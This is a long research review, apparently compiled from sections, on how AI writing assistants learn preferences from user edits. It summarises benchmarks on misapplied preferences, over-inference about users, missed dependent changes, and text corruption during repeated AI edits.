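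Clinicians differ widely in how they edit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how they changed the vocabulary of AI drafts. The number of everyday terms fell by an average of 16.5 for 175 of them and by 133.2 for another 28, probably because those 28 restructured whole drafts. An assistant that learned from everyone's edits together could mistake the habits of those 28 for a general rule.

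Edits to how certain a statement sounds are especially hard to classify. According to *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians who replaced parts of AI drafts added hedging more often than they removed it. The pattern varied by specialty and by AI vendor. Some of these edits may therefore correct one tool's overconfidence, and a rule learned from them could be wrong for a different tool. Others may reflect a doubt about one patient. Jeong and colleagues' experiments can't settle this, because only about 1% of the simulated changes in medical content adjusted certainty.

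### How close do people get to their own style?

Baumler and colleagues found that people who edit an AI draft to sound like themselves still end up with text closer to the AI's style than to their own. Each participant chose six kinds of personal writing and listed some details to include in each. OpenAI's o4-mini turned four of the lists into drafts, which the participant edited for at least two minutes each. The participant wrote the other two texts alone.

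The researchers scored similarity in style, with 1 as the maximum. On the tasks where participants cared most about style, editing raised the text's similarity to their own unaided writing from 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered its similarity to AI writing from 0.73 to 0.69. Editing closed only about two-fifths of the gap between the two scores.

This comparison may slightly overstate how much the edited texts differed from people's own writing, because it used different kinds of text, such as an edited eulogy and the same person's unaided thank-you letter. But the researchers also excluded anyone who never edited a draft, whose texts would have stayed closer to the AI's style.

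What writers change is much better evidence of their taste than what they leave alone. Participants often left in words they hardly ever used themselves. "Exploring" and "guiding" each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts they edited, and they removed each word only twice. Each word appeared at most once in the texts they wrote unaided, though those were a smaller sample. An assistant that treated the edited text as the writer's ideal would conclude that these participants like both words.

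Participants edited the drafts for different reasons. They said they had corrected facts in about 31% of the drafts, although the drafts were based on details they had supplied. One edit changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call", presumably to correct a fact about how two people call each other. Another changed "assistance" to "help", which looks like a matter of taste. Some participants switched to British spelling, which is a convention.

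One participant added two lines with no space after the commas and "another" misspelled as "anotjer". This raised the similarity to their own style from 0.57 to 0.80, and correcting the apparent typos brought it down to 0.70. The same person had left out the space after every comma in their unaided writing. An assistant could score well by copying this habit, but probably few writers would want it to.

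### Three questions to ask about an edit

When a writer adds a fact the assistant had no way of knowing, such as the loss of the Harlow contract, that edit should not change how the assistant drafts other reports. Within the same report, the assistant can use the edit as a source and look for other passages that assume the contract is still in place.

An edit should not become a rule if it would not hold in other passages. Cutting a sentence to save space, for example, applies only to that passage. A corrected founding year applies wherever that year is mentioned, but not to other dates. Changing "in order to" to "to" works almost anywhere.

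An edit should not become a general rule if another reader wouldn't want it. A colleague reading the same chapter would want the right founding year, and would also want "clients" if they knew the house style. But they might be happy with "in order to", so the assistant should apply the preference against it only to this writer's text. An explanation added for new employees also shouldn't carry over if the next document is for lawyers.

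The first and third questions adapt two of Jeong and colleagues' axes, and the second adds scope. They have not been tried as a test for ordinary prose. An assistant can often answer the first by searching the material it had. Leaving the third to a model is riskier, because GPT-5.5 identified personal edits poorly. Unless a style guide indicates otherwise, the assistant would do better to treat a change of wording as one person's taste until someone else makes the same change.

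## How often are learned preferences applied where they do not belong?

Nobody appears to have directly measured how often assistants overgeneralize from a person's edits. Most of the available figures are about preferences that users stated outright or that software stored from earlier conversations. Researchers call it over-personalization when an assistant applies a preference in a context that rules it out.

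Gröner and Chiou had an assistant infer preferences from real people's edits, but each participant wrote for a single audience, so there was no wrong context in which to apply a preference. PRELUDE varied the context, but it measured total editing rather than how often preferences were misapplied. In a direct test, an assistant would learn a preference from edits and then face pairs of new situations, one where the writer wants it applied and one where they don't. *PairPref* (2026) has 1,227 such pairs, but they test preferences that an assistant already remembers.

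An assistant that learns from edits first infers a description of the user's preference, such as "formal, no slang", and then decides whether to apply it to the next document. The existing studies mostly test the second step, which is much the same whether the user stated the preference or the assistant inferred it from edits. They provide little evidence about mistakes in the first step, so an assistant that learns from edits could make all the errors they report and also infer the wrong preference. One advantage of edits is that each comes with the document it was made in, which gives some clue to its scope.

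The closest thing to a direct test is *RLVF* (2024), which used 100 pieces of written feedback, each meant to apply only in some contexts, and checked whether models that had learned the feedback also followed it elsewhere. A training method designed to prevent overgeneralization greatly reduced it, and the models followed the feedback only slightly less where it was relevant. But users had put that feedback into words, which they don't do when they make an edit.

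### Personal style in formal letters

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a task close to ordinary writing. The models wrote formal messages for ten invented users, to recipients such as a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Each user's stored profile held about 150 details, including five style preferences. Human annotators decided beforehand which preferences suited each message. For the tax official, for example, they allowed bold type but not jokes. Another model checked which preferences showed up in the text, and its judgments matched those of human annotators 88.67% of the time.

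Some of the failures are obvious. One loan application addressed the bank's officer as "Financial Wizard", and a message to an insurance agent called the user "Rambo" because the user liked that nickname.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied (recall) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 0.46 |
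| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 49.8% | 0.40 |

(The precision figures follow from the two rates and the number of preferences, 1,287 unsuitable and 663 suitable.)

A model that applied every preference to every message would have a precision of 0.34, so Gemini 3 Pro was hardly selective. Mistral 7B made the fewest unsuitable changes only because it often ignored preferences, whether or not they fit the message. All ten models could recall every preference when asked, so the problem wasn't forgetting.

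An explicit instruction to apply only suitable preferences cut the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable ones from 86.5% to 12.8%, while it still applied 84.9% of the suitable ones. GPT-5.2 improved less, from 41.0% to 21.5%. Letting a model reason before answering made it apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable.

Newer models have since replaced all of these and may do better. The annotators kept only clear-cut cases, which should make the test easier than real correspondence. But the test may also overstate the harm of misapplied preferences, because few writers ask for the voice of a comedian, and avoiding "in order to" in a loan application would do no harm.

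### Deciding gets worse when the model also has to write

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, asked why models apply preferences that they seem able to reject. They used the formal messages from BenchPreS and two sets of everyday requests from an older benchmark, one with the user's preferences stated and one where the model had to infer them from past conversations. Each preference had a correct label for the given request, either "apply" or "suppress".

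They tested four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, asking for only the labels, only the answer, or both in one response. GPT-5.4 then scored each answer from 1 to 10 for leakage, their term for how strongly an answer reflects preferences that the model should have suppressed. Gemma-4-31B got 99% of the "suppress" cases right when it gave only labels for the formal messages, but its leakage score was 9.44 when it wrote the messages.

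These are averages over the four models:

| Material | Correct "suppress" labels, labels only | Leakage, answer only | Leakage, labels and answer together | Leakage, labels in a separate request first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal messages | 88% | 9.3 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Everyday requests, stated preferences | 78% | 8.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Everyday requests, preferences inferred from conversations | 71% | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

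A model could fail here because it no longer detects that a preference is out of place, because it makes the wrong decision, or because it makes the right decision and then fails to follow it. The researchers tested the first possibility by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could still recover the correct label when the model's task was to write an answer, so the information was present. In responses with both labels and an answer, cases where the answer followed a wrong label outnumbered cases where it contradicted a correct one in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and material. Labels were also less accurate when the model had to write an answer too. On the formal messages, the smallest model's share of correct "suppress" labels fell from 84% to 19%.

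That left the question of whether the models had become worse at telling the two kinds of preference apart or just readier to say "apply". The researchers measured a score for each preference at the moment the model chose its label:

score = log P(apply) − log P(suppress).

Telling the model that it would have to write a personalized answer afterwards raised this score for every model and every set of requests. On the formal messages, Ministral-3-14B's score rose by 2.44 on average. That multiplies the odds of "apply" by about 11, so a probability of 0.20 would rise to 0.74, reversing the decision. When the second task was only to write "Task completed.", the scores hardly rose and sometimes fell.

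The models' ability to rank the preferences barely changed. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the chance that a suitable preference scored higher than an unsuitable one changed by no more than the margin of error. Jang and colleagues conclude that having to write an answer creates an apply bias, which means that the model uses a preference on weaker grounds. But a simple lean towards "apply" wouldn't explain why Gemma-4-31B also got fewer "apply" labels right on the formal messages when it labeled and answered together (64%, down from 88%).

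If the bias is a steady shift, subtracting it should help. The researchers estimated the average shift on a fifth of the cases and subtracted it from the scores in the rest. For Ministral-3-14B on the formal messages, correct "suppress" labels rose from 62% to 85%. But the effect on the finished answers was often small. On the everyday requests with stated preferences, the same model's leakage fell only from 5.05 to 4.72. The correction also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial products don't offer.

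Asking for the labels in a separate request works with any model, and on the formal messages it cut leakage from 9.3 to 2.2. But it did no better than labeling and answering together in the last row of the table, which is the closest to learning from edits because the model has to work out the preference for itself. The models mislabeled 29% of the unsuitable preferences even when labeling was their only task, and a separate request can't correct those mistakes.

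Another approach is to decide a preference's scope when storing it. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that learns rules from users' written corrections to coding agents. The system determines whether each rule should last and where it applies, and doesn't activate rules whose scope is unclear. An assistant this strict about edits would store very few rules, since edits rarely make their scope clear.

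### Attraction bias

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark of everyday requests. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them fall asleep. The assistant should ignore the preference, because following it would keep the user awake. In other cases, a preference should have a supporting or dominant role in the answer.

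People correctly ignored an irrelevant preference 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although the models were instructed to judge whether each preference was relevant. When a request came with three to eight preferences, all irrelevant, people rejected all of them in 75% of cases, and the models did so in 0% to 12%. Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The three larger models fit that pattern, but the smallest model did worst, so the results from these four models are weak evidence of a trend.

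They attribute the failures to attraction bias. A language model is more likely to write words that are in its prompt, or related to them, even when those words have nothing to do with the request. In their example, a user asks for a gift for a cat. An irrelevant preference in the prompt raises the probability of words such as "reunion" and "lively", and the answer drifts towards a party. The wording of a preference description learned from edits could presumably have the same effect.

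Attraction bias can't be the whole explanation, because Jang and colleagues saw the shift towards "apply" before the model started writing its answer. The two effects could easily add up. Attraction bias gives an assistant a good reason to leave a rejected preference out of the prompt, so that its wording can't influence the text.

Memory systems often bring up stored details where they don't belong. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that such systems retrieved these details even for questions unrelated to anything the user had said, much as CIPHER always retrieves the nearest documents. The models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. On unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini scored between 38.0 and 77.6 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references when it used various memory systems. It scored 99.9 without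 memory, when it had little to bring up. However, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding memory increased over-personalization in some models and reduced it in others.

Feng and colleagues' remedy applies pragmatic inference to the user's request. Someone who wanted a party-themed gift for a cat would probably have mentioned the party, so a request that doesn't mention it is evidence against that intent. The assistant ranks the possible intents by how well each explains the request's wording and by how plausible each is given the stored preferences, then picks the one with the best combined rank.

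On failures collected from a commercial assistant, this approach handled 83% of the preferences correctly, compared with 55% for an ordinary prompt. A simple reminder to check relevance handled only 24%, even though a similar instruction had helped in BenchPreS. Designers would have to test such a reminder on their own model before relying on it.

### Inferring too much about the user

An assistant can also overgeneralize when it first writes the description. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes bullet points and concise structures in work emails. The assistant could reasonably format a meeting summary as an outline, but it would be overgeneralizing if it decided that the user is impatient and replied bluntly in casual conversation.

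Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured this kind of leap with a benchmark named MirageBench. Twelve models each received three facts about an invented person, for instance that they are a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend and have a cat that knocked over their coffee. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12, sorted each claim about the person into one of four classes:

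| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a given fact | They have a cat |
| Reasonable | Takes one common-sense step from a fact | They enjoy physical activity |
| Stereotype | Relies on what is typical of a group | A software engineer's apartment is probably modern and functional |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | They have mentored junior colleagues |

(The first two examples are made up for illustration.)

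The last two classes count as over-inference. The judge based its choice on the three facts alone, so a guess that matched the person's hidden profile still counted as an error. A human annotator labeled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers, and agreed with it 95.0% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

Across 143,616 claims, the rate of over-inference ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. It varied even more by task, with 27.0% for claims about gifts and 57.8% for those about apartments. A model can hardly describe a stranger's apartment from three facts without making things up, so less demanding tasks would have produced a lower rate.

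The models made far fewer errors when they only had to list what they could infer from the facts: the judge found 0.7% to 4.6% of their inferences incorrect. The study by Jang and colleagues also found that models did worse when they had to produce a text.

Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which models kept a profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred details to 125. One profile still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user had described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The pilot covered only two invented users, and the growth is unsurprising because the prompt told the models to keep earlier details. But a preference description that an assistant updates after every edit could become similarly cluttered.

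MirageBench is weak evidence about edits because the errors it covers are unsupported statements about a person, while an assistant that learns from edits mostly needs to know how that person wants a text to read. A model inferred 11 preferences from one participant's shortened summary, which suggests that models also make unsupported inferences from edits, but nobody has counted how often.

### Can a model judge recognize overuse?

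Most of these studies use one language model to check the work of another. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such judges do. It contains 403 scenarios, each with a conversation history, a new request and two answers, one that uses the history properly and one with a deliberate error. In one scenario, a user first accepts only online options but later prefers a mix of online and in-person, and the bad answer still follows the earlier preference.

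A judge saw one answer at a time and had to say whether it used the history properly, too little or too much. The published results cover four judges:

| Judge | Recognized overuse | Recognized underuse | Objected to a proper answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.5% | 52.3% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5 | 75.5% | 54.6% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.6% | 58.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.7% | 19.2% | 2.5% |

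The judges often noticed a problem but misidentified it. They classified 26.6% of the answers that neglected a relevant preference as overusing an irrelevant one. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly.

Because of these differences, the choice of judge could more than double the measured rate of overuse without any change in the assistant. Suppose an assistant overuses preferences in 40% of its answers and the rest are fine. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the measured rate would be about 17% or 18%. With Kimi K2.5, it would be 32% to 47%, depending on how many of its false alarms were about overuse.

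People weren't reliable either. On a sample of 100 scenarios, two annotators recognized 94.4% of underuse, where an answer neglected something it should have used, but on average only 56.3% of overuse, where it used something it shouldn't have. A writer who reviews an assistant's work may also miss overuse more often than underuse. Some of the deliberate overuse may not have seemed wrong to the annotators, in which case the correct labels are open to dispute.

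The finding affects some of the earlier studies more than others. Yoon and colleagues had people decide which preferences were suitable, so their judge only had to spot things like an emoji or a joke. Feng and colleagues needed no judge to compare the models' labels with the correct ones. The judge in MirageBench had to make that difficult decision itself. Its close agreement with one human annotator is reassuring but doesn't show that other people would agree.

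### The rates side by side

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 models had a median failure rate of 53% when their memory held details from an unrelated part of the user's life. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the figure describes difficult cases rather than everyday use.

| Study | What counted as an error | Material | Rate |
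|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Applying a style preference that doesn't suit the recipient | Formal messages by 10 models | 38% to 86% |
| Jang and colleagues | Labeling such a preference "apply" | The same messages, 4 smaller models | 1% to 21% with labels only, 10% to 81% with an answer to write |
| Feng and colleagues | Not choosing "ignore" for an irrelevant preference | Everyday requests with one preference, 4 models | 62% to 94% (people: 14%) |
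| Hu and colleagues | Irrelevant, repetitive or overly agreeable use of memory | 1,700 questions, 6 models | Scores 26% to 61% lower than without memory |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Letting an unrelated memory affect the answer | 200 questions chosen to provoke it, 18 models | Median 53% |
| Sun and colleagues | Making a claim about the user that three facts don't support | Six writing and advice tasks, 12 models | 35% to 49% |
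| Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues | Failing, as a judge, to recognize overuse | 151 deliberately flawed answers, 4 judges | 21% to 58% |

Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they are shares of different things, such as unsuitable preferences, claims about a person or whole answers, and because some researchers chose difficult cases while others chose clear ones. Even material from a single benchmark can give very different results. In Feng and colleagues' tests, models failed to ignore 62% to 94% of irrelevant preferences, while in Jang and colleagues' tests, models mislabeled only 19% to 26% of them on a translated selection of the requests. Jang and colleagues used different models and gave them two labels to choose from instead of three. None of the rates estimates how often an assistant that had seen a writer change "customers" to "clients" twice would make the same change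 where the writer didn't want it.

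## How often are needed changes missed?

Language models rarely miss a place that repeats the edited number or label, but they are much more likely to miss a sentence that depends on it and uses different words. In Kruthof's EditPropBench, the best model failed to update about 7% of all dependent sentences, but about 30% of those with indirect wording.

### Which sentences should change

To count missed changes, a researcher needs a complete list of the sentences that should change. Real papers don't come with such a list, so Kruthof used a program to write artificial papers from a fact graph. The graph records which facts follow from others and which sentences depend on each fact. When the dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, its size label, which is determined by the number of documents, changes from "medium-scale" to "small-scale". Every sentence that depends on either fact then needs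 revision.

A fact graph for the company report would link the founding year to the company's age, and that age to a phrase such as "almost forty years of experience". If the writer corrects 1987 to 1978, that phrase is wrong too.

GPT-5-mini reworded the generated sentences to make them sound more natural. The main test has 122 cases, with an average of nearly 16 dependent sentences each. These are of four types, shown here with the results for Claude Opus 4.7, the best model:

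| Type of sentence | Example | Sentences | Updated when editing directly | Updated when planning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the number | "215 paper-like documents" | 1,239 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Uses the standard label | "medium-scale" | 226 | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Implicit: uses a paraphrase from a short fixed list | "of intermediate scope" | 168 | 72.6% | 60.1% |
| Free-form: uses any other wording | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 274 | 70.1% | 51.5% |

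(The percentages follow from the published counts and leave out a few sentences that the model should have deleted.)

EditPropBench has three main scores: the share of directly targeted sentences that received the new value, the share of dependent sentences that the model updated (a form of recall), and the share of unrelated sentences that the model damaged.

### What the models missed

Five models edited the papers directly and updated between 14.8% and 70.5% of the implicit and free-form sentences. Even Opus left about one dependent sentence per case out of date. Most of its failures were sentences it hadn't touched. One still described a dataset that had grown from 90 items to 195 as "limited to a focused handful of items". A writer reviewing a list of the model's changes would not see that sentence.

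Opus did worse when it had to write a short plan before editing, updating only 55.5% of the implicit and free-form sentences. It got 34 right that it had missed without a plan, but missed 106 that it had updated without one. GPT-5-mini also failed on many sentences it had got right without planning. Kruthof suggests that the plan may have left sentences out, made the model too cautious or taken up too much of the prompt, but didn't test these explanations. An assistant that lists the places to change before changing them could have the same problem.

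An overall score can be high despite these failures. On a second set of papers that mixed easy and hard sentences, plain find and replace updated 75.0% of the dependent sentences because it got the easy ones right. Easy sentences make up 77% of the main set. Of the four models tested on the mixed set, which did not include Opus, GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 90.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lowest, at 77.3%.

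Kruthof doesn't publish the damage score for any model. The only published figure, 0.007, is for a program that returned every paper unchanged, and it comes from one mistake by the model that judged the results. EditPropBench therefore can't show whether the more thorough models also changed more sentences they should have left alone.

### How far to trust these figures

The results depend heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgment. When a revised sentence didn't contain a recognized form of the new value, Sonnet decided whether it fitted the new fact. Opus got credit for 325 implicit and free-form sentences, 295 of them on the basis of Sonnet's decision. In a check of 64 items, Sonnet agreed well with an independent person about whether a sentence had changed as required. Their agreement score was 0.87 on those two types, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

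Two people, one of them Kruthof, agreed no better than chance about whether a sentence should have changed at all (an agreement score of −0.04). Such scores can be near zero when almost every answer is the same, so they may have disagreed about only a few sentences. But a writer might also disagree with the fact graph. The published examples include 95 items classed as small-scale and 185 as medium-scale, and not everyone would make that distinction.

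The models also had an easier task than an assistant that learns from a demonstrated edit, because their instructions specified the fact, its old value and its new value. An assistant that saw only "215" become "80" would first have to work out that the dataset had shrunk. It would probably miss more of the needed changes, although models newer than Opus 4.7 may miss fewer.

Kruthof found implicit or free-form sentences in 37.2% of the real papers checked, with a margin of error from about 31% to 44%. Every case in the benchmark has at least one such sentence, so an editor may have fewer chances to miss a needed change in a typical real paper.

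### Dependencies that the text doesn't show

Sometimes the document doesn't contain the information an assistant needs to make all the changes that follow from an edit. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) tested models on structured records, such as travel plans and invoices, that an assistant had built up in conversation. In one case, a user planning a trip from May 14 asks to check into the hotel three days after the trip begins. The record stores only the check-in date, May 17. If the start of the trip later moves to May 17, the check-in should move to May 20, but the assistant can work this out only from the conversation.

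Six models got between 68.3% and 93.0% of Kikuta's cases completely right when they had both the record and the conversation. Without the conversation, Qwen3.5-122B's score fell from 90.3% to 81.7% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 93.0% to 90.7%. Most errors were missed changes, even though the prompt included an instruction to follow every dependency to its end. Kikuta designed each case to have one right answer, but prose often has no single right answer.

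A model can also map a document's dependencies before anyone edits it. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) links passages to the figures, definitions and sections they rely on. For each edit, it gives the model only the linked passages, usually 10% to 15% of the document. Programs scored the edited documents for consistency by checking things like cross-references, key terms and section numbers. Across 1,900 test cases, the average score was 76% with LEDGER, compared with 57% when the model received the full document.

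That comparison may overstate LEDGER's advantage, because the full-document version changed only the section named in the request. When the researchers gave the model the full document but kept the rest of LEDGER, consistency was 68%, so choosing the right passages still seems to help. Moving or renumbering sections was the hardest kind of edit, with a score of 54%. These figures don't measure how often needed changes are missed, but a cross-reference that still points to the old section number is a clear example of a missed change.

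### What it costs to miss less

An assistant can miss fewer needed changes by editing more freely, but it will then make more unwanted ones. Kikuta had each model attempt the same revision five times and combined the attempts in different ways. Accepting every change that appeared in any attempt introduced many unwanted changes. When only changes that appeared in all five attempts were accepted, many correct ones were lost, and the share of cases completely right fell by 13 to 21 percentage points compared with a single attempt. Having the model choose one of four complete attempts worked better, raising that share by 3 to 13 points.

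The closest test to learning from a demonstrated edit involves renaming things in code. *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who renames `CustomerAccount` to `ClientAccount` and may also want `processCustomerProfile` to become `processClientProfile`. An ordinary rename command changes only the name it was given. The researchers collected 157 groups of related renames from real projects, gave each tool one rename from a group, and checked whether it found the others.

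GPT-5, working from a single prompt, found 22% of the needed changes with a precision of 60%. Codex, a coding agent that could search the whole project, found 73% using GPT-5.4-mini, but its precision was 28%. Another agent replaced "doc" with "document" throughout a project, making more than 3,700 unnecessary renames.

The researchers' own tool, CoRenameAgent, also searches the project, but it asks the programmer to accept or reject each suggestion. It uses the rejections to add conditions to its rule, such as leaving alone any names that other programs rely on. On about half of the groups, the researchers added these features one at a time to o4-mini, an older OpenAI model:

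| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 46% | 17% |
| Also searches the project | 11% | 64% |
| Also lets the programmer reject suggestions | 20% | 63% |
| Also adds conditions based on rejections | 47% | 56% |

Searching the project found far more of the wanted renames, but about nine in ten suggestions were wrong. Adding conditions restored the precision, and although some conditions were too strict, they lowered recall by only 7 points. This was easier than it would be in practice, because a simulated programmer accepted or rejected every suggestion correctly.

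In a week-long trial, 20 graduate students accepted 91% of the tool's suggestions, so people seem to find them useful. But the acceptance rate doesn't measure how many renames the tool missed. Blue-Pencil's perfect recall is similarly limited, because it covered only the edits Blue-Pencil was able to learn.

The recorded renames may also be incomplete. Bellur and colleagues counted only the original programmers' renames as correct, so a tool that found a name the programmers had overlooked would lose points.

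### People miss places too

Bellur and colleagues surveyed 30 programmers who had recently made a group of related renames. One had relied on memory and left the old name in a few places. In another project, a reviewer pointed out renames that the programmer had missed. *Investigating and Recommending Co-Changed Entities for JavaScript Programs* (2021) describes a case where eight functions needed the same new line of code and the developers left it out of one. It also cites a finding that programmers were over five times more precise at locating wrong changes than at locating missing ones.

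Studies of copied code give some idea of how often needed changes are missed. Programmers often copy a piece of code and adapt it, so a mistake in the original may need fixing in every copy. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, 2016) examined three systems at a German company and found that developers had fixed half of the faults in copied code in every copy. The other half weren't all oversights, because a fix sometimes belongs in only one copy.

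Wagner and colleagues summarize two earlier studies that tried to separate oversights from deliberate differences. In one, developers reviewed groups of copies that had come to differ and said 28% of the groups contained unintended differences. About half of those differences were faults. In the other, researchers examined the history of three projects and judged only 15% of changes to be unintentionally inconsistent. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of groups and the second is a share of changes. The second also relies on outsiders guessing what programmers meant.

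There is less evidence for prose. *Correct Me If You Can*, a 2020 study of people correcting machine translations, found that they sometimes left errors of meaning in place when the same sentence had more obvious problems. In one case, the machine had changed a software program's name, and the people correcting the translation didn't change it back.

*APEX-VW* (Escribe, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides a better record of how often editors have to repeat a correction. Two professional translators corrected English-to-Spanish machine translations of seven British health service documents, totalling about 42,000 words. One document uses "virtual ward" 35 times, and the machine nearly always translated it as "sala virtual". The translators preferred "unidad de hospitalización virtual", so they had to make much the same correction repeatedly.

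The dataset doesn't show how many of these places the translators missed. A third linguist checked the translations for consistency, so the finished texts probably contain few of the original oversights. Escribe and colleagues suggest that future work could mark where translators repeated a correction, which would make such oversights easier to study.

Even a careful editor is likely to miss something in a long enough text. Suppose an editor overlooks one place in 50, a made-up rate, independently each time. The editor would then get all 35 places right only about half the time. Another document in the dataset uses "virtual ward" 254 times, and the chance of getting all of those right would be less than 1%. Searching for the machine's usual translation would help, but it would find only 219 of the 254, because the machine also used "unidad virtual", "distrito virtual" and several others.

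## How often does the meaning change?

Nobody appears to have measured how often an assistant changes a document's meaning while extending a person's edits. Kruthof didn't publish the models' scores for damage to unrelated sentences. The closest evidence comes from 2026 tests in which models edited documents, code and essays on instruction. Most single edits left the rest of the text intact, but a minority did a lot of damage.

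### Two sources of drift

Sometimes the rule itself is wrong for a passage, so even software that follows it perfectly will make a mistake. The quoted complaint from 2019 is one example. The company report might also say "Customers become clients when they sign a contract", which Rule B would turn into the nonsensical "Clients become clients when they sign a contract".

The other way the meaning changes is that the model alters words the rule doesn't mention. Even if the rule is exactly what the writer wanted, an assistant replacing "customers" with "clients" might also drop "most" from the sentence. Preventing this error takes a more careful model, whereas protecting the quotation would have taken a narrower rule.

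### Why rewriting a passage is riskier than replacing a word

A program that replaces one word leaves the rest of the text unchanged, but a model that writes out the whole passage again has to copy every other word and could get any of them wrong. As a made-up example, suppose a model wrongly changes one word in every 10,000 it copies, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 5% on a 500-word page and 95% in a 30,000-word report.

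*TeXFix-Bench* (August 2026) tested models on repairing the source files of documents that no longer compiled, meaning that software could not turn them into finished pages. The typical successful repair kept all the text, but 13.6% to 18.5% of successful repairs, depending on the model, lost or altered a material share of it, scoring below 0.95 out of 1 for preserved content. With a stricter cutoff of 0.99, the range was 26.9% to 35.5%. Llama-4 Maverick had the third-highest rate of successful repairs but the worst record for preserving text, while Qwen3.7-max had the lowest success rate and the best record. A test that checks only whether the file compiles therefore rewards models that rewrite aggressively.

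Software can also limit which parts of a document a model may change. In *RevGuard* (2026), an agent asked to change a paper's title can preview and undo its edit, but it can't quietly extend its permission to other parts of the paper. A limit like this could protect the word "most" if it covered single words and not whole paragraphs, but it wouldn't fix a bad rule.

### What happens after many edits

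DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft researchers released in April 2026, tests how well models preserve documents over repeated edits. It covers 19 models and 52 professional domains, including Python code, recipes, fiction and music notation. Each edit has a second instruction that reverses it, so a model that made no mistakes would end up with the original document. For example, a model might reorder a document's sections, record the old order in a separate file, and then use that file to restore the old order.

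After ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, a program compares the result with the original. It checks the content, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and ignores superficial formatting differences. The best models of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, corrupted about 25% of the content on average. In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* gave a range of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, but less than 1% for Python.

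A few critical failures, round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points out of 100, caused about 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly introduced errors into content they kept, which is probably harder for a writer to notice.

These are GPT-5.4's scores under different conditions, where 100 means that the original came back intact:

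| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without irrelevant files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| With tools for running code and handling files | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Short documents (1,000 tokens) | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Long documents (10,000 tokens) | 90.1 | 59.9 |

(The document lengths come from a separate experiment.)

Length and repetition each made the other's effect worse. Irrelevant files hardly mattered at first but lowered scores by more than six points by the end. When the researchers continued to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60.

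DELEGATE-52 is weak evidence of what happens when an assistant extends a word swap, because many of its edits reorganize a whole document, and models did much better on local changes. Nobody checked the work between steps, whereas a writer might notice a ruined chapter before asking for the next edit. Microsoft Research describes the benchmark as a stress test and says commercial products can add their own checks. The tested models date from March 2026 or earlier. GPT-4o, from November 2024, scored only 14.7 on the standard test, so models released since GPT-5.4 may well do much better.

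### Correct code and oversized edits

When a researcher plants a bug in working code, the smallest fix is already known, because it only has to undo the bug. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, used this in September to measure how much more than necessary models change. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions. Half of the fixes required changing just one token, such as a name or a symbol. For each repair that passed the function's tests, they calculated

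excess = distance from the buggy code to the model's repair − distance from the buggy code to the smallest fix.

Each distance is the edit distance in tokens, divided by the length of the longer version. If a function has 100 tokens and the smallest fix replaces one of them, a model that replaces 20 has an excess of 0.19.

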